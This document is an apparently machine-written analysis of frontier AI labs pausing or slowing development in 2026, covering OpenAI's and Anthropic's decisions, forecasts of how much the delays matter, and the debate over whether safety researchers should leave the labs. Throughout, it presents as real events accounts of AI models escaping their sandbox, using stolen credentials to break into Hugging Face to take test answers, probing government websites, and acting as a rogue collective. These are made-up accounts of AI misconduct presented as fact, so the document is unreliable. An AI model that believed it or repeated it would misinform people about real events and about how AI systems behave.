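More than 1,200 lab employees had signed the July statement by the day after it appeared, and the count later reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind.

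*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It said that each company was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

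The statement is awkward for anyone who hopes to steer labs one at a time, because senior people at four rival companies signed it and it describes the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. But three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down alone, at least briefly.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

During an internal cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Yang writes that Pachocki admitted OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect this sort of behavior but had not applied them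 because it had underestimated the model.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had first said on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" Astra reaching that level, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI had pledged to pause work on such a model until it had better controls.

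OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then restarted some of it. The largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Liu (2026) reported these details in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

OpenAI's pause is the best evidence so far that a safety policy can make a lab hold back. It counts somewhat against Karnofsky's claim in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. But the slowdown may not have been significant, since customers already had Astra by September 11. OpenAI might also have paused without any written threshold, because its models had just attacked another company.

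The second pause is harder to explain. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Transluce separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site, which OpenAI did not confirm. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, reports both the disclosure and Transluce's claim, and a reader could easily conclude that one of them caused the pause.

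Safety organizations probably didn't cause OpenAI's training pause. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI stopped because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after 11 days, so the pause would have begun around September 20, several days before the announcement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that during the pause the company strengthened its offline training environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them.

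### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet. He thought proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

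Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation, according to a passage that Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November it nevertheless acted alone and moved its next model's pretraining from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

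After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its own waiting period an experiment.

### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably understates this effect slightly. The estimate is low because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

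The waiting period does more. Suppose a new model would let a lab do research 20% faster than its current one. If the lab waits 14 days, it gets through work that the new model would have finished in just under 12, so it loses a little over two days. The losses add up if the lab waits again after every improvement. Lifland's estimates assume that it does:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
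|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead while the world gains a couple of days. The forecast also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Making its weights much harder to steal would be worth more than the delay.

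### Which causes mattered most

The incidents are the best-supported explanation for the pledges. OpenAI named the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for its first pause, and its second followed another escape onto the internet. However, Altman told reporters that no single event had been decisive and that researchers had seen varying degrees of misalignment as the models improved faster than expected. The incidents also explain OpenAI's decisions better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems too, but the company announced no delay until four months after disclosing this. Amodei's worry about AI speeding up its own development fits the November decision better.

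Outside evaluators mostly published too late to start the slowdown. METR published its investigation of the break-in on August 26, after OpenAI had announced its first pause. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in early August that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine test. Liu lists this among the events behind the pause, though it wasn't one of the two reasons OpenAI gave. METR's investigation had more effect on Amodei, who linked to it when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective".

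Employees probably had more influence on what the chief executives said than on when they stopped training. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), noted that Amodei's essay appeared days after Coxon's resignation. But Amodei had already signed the employees' statement in July. On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects this shift with resignations and warnings from former researchers as well as the incidents. OpenAI's August pause came before Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Altman's remarks to staff.

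Neither lab cited government pressure as a reason for slowing down, but a company would gain little by saying it had acted out of fear. The June order had shown what officials could do to a lab's products. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* put the August slowdown in the same headline as a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that by November, calls for restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to shift. This makes it plausible that the labs wanted to look responsible before someone forced them to slow down. However, the evidence is circumstantial and would look much the same if they had been worried only about their models.

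OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against pausing. Its investors were already disappointed in August, when its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion. The risk of falling further behind makes the pause more convincing as a sacrifice. But some online commenters suspected that a safety pause could also be an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders can't tell the difference. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab in that position gives up less by pausing a training run if it can use the chips to serve customers.

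Anthropic's delay came less than two weeks after its stock market debut, but its investors don't seem to have minded. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since a company that had just finished pretraining might have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another answered that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably blow the whistle. That is reasonable, but nobody outside the company has confirmed what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November.

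### Leave, stay or legislate

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people at the frontier labs who prioritize safety to leave. The general argument for leaving is that the labs depend on these people's skills and on the reputation they bring, and would have to change if they left. Amodei unintentionally supplies some evidence for this. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice, which suggests that labs would also respond to losing staff.

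But Amodei's candidates went to a rival. A researcher who leaves the industry takes nothing to a competitor, and the lab may hire someone less worried. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the story because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice. He also objects that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to pull others along on safety, a poor trade if the best safety standards on offer are still badly inadequate.

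The case for staying often rests on comparing odds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when your own lab builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is fine, but the percentages are guesses by people with jobs and stock at stake. People at every lab can make the same argument with their own lab as the safe one. The calculation also ignores that stopping, or resigning in large numbers, might help slow everyone.

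Staying also has practical benefits. OpenAI was able to move researchers into alignment and monitoring quickly after the break-in only because it still employed people who could do the work. The July statement got attention because its signers worked for the companies they were worried about. However, neither benefit required the labs to stop for long.

Others want the government to decide. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. In November he proposed extending this power to training and to use inside the company.

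The head of a frontier lab now asks for capability restrictions, which the cooperative strategy was supposed to work without. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He doubts that testing each model against a danger threshold can work yet, and would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

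### Did cooperation prepare the ground?

Safety organizations had at least prepared some of the tools. OpenAI's threshold is a type of policy that METR helped invent, and it gave the company an existing rule to invoke in August. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators names METR as an example, and his proposed law would need competent testers. The White House accord also relies on outside auditors. The evidence is fairly good that earlier cooperation shaped what the labs and Amodei proposed once they were alarmed, but much weaker that it caused their alarm.

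Restrictions also arrived without cooperation. The June order used export controls, and there is no public sign that officials needed an evaluator's report or a lab's safety policy to issue it. Hugging Face would have caught the intruders even if METR had never existed. Cooperation therefore seems to have had almost no effect on when the slowdown happened.

Whether support for disclosure delayed stronger rules is the hardest part to judge. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic concluded that transparency was the right approach, because nobody yet knew how the dangers would appear, and it went on to back disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now says that such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Habryka would say they felt that way partly because respected people kept asking for so little. Amodei's account shows that a leading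 lab backed disclosure for years before it asked for a power to block releases, but not that Congress would have granted that power sooner. The best reason to doubt that it would have is that Congress still hadn't done so by December 2026, even with Anthropic asking.
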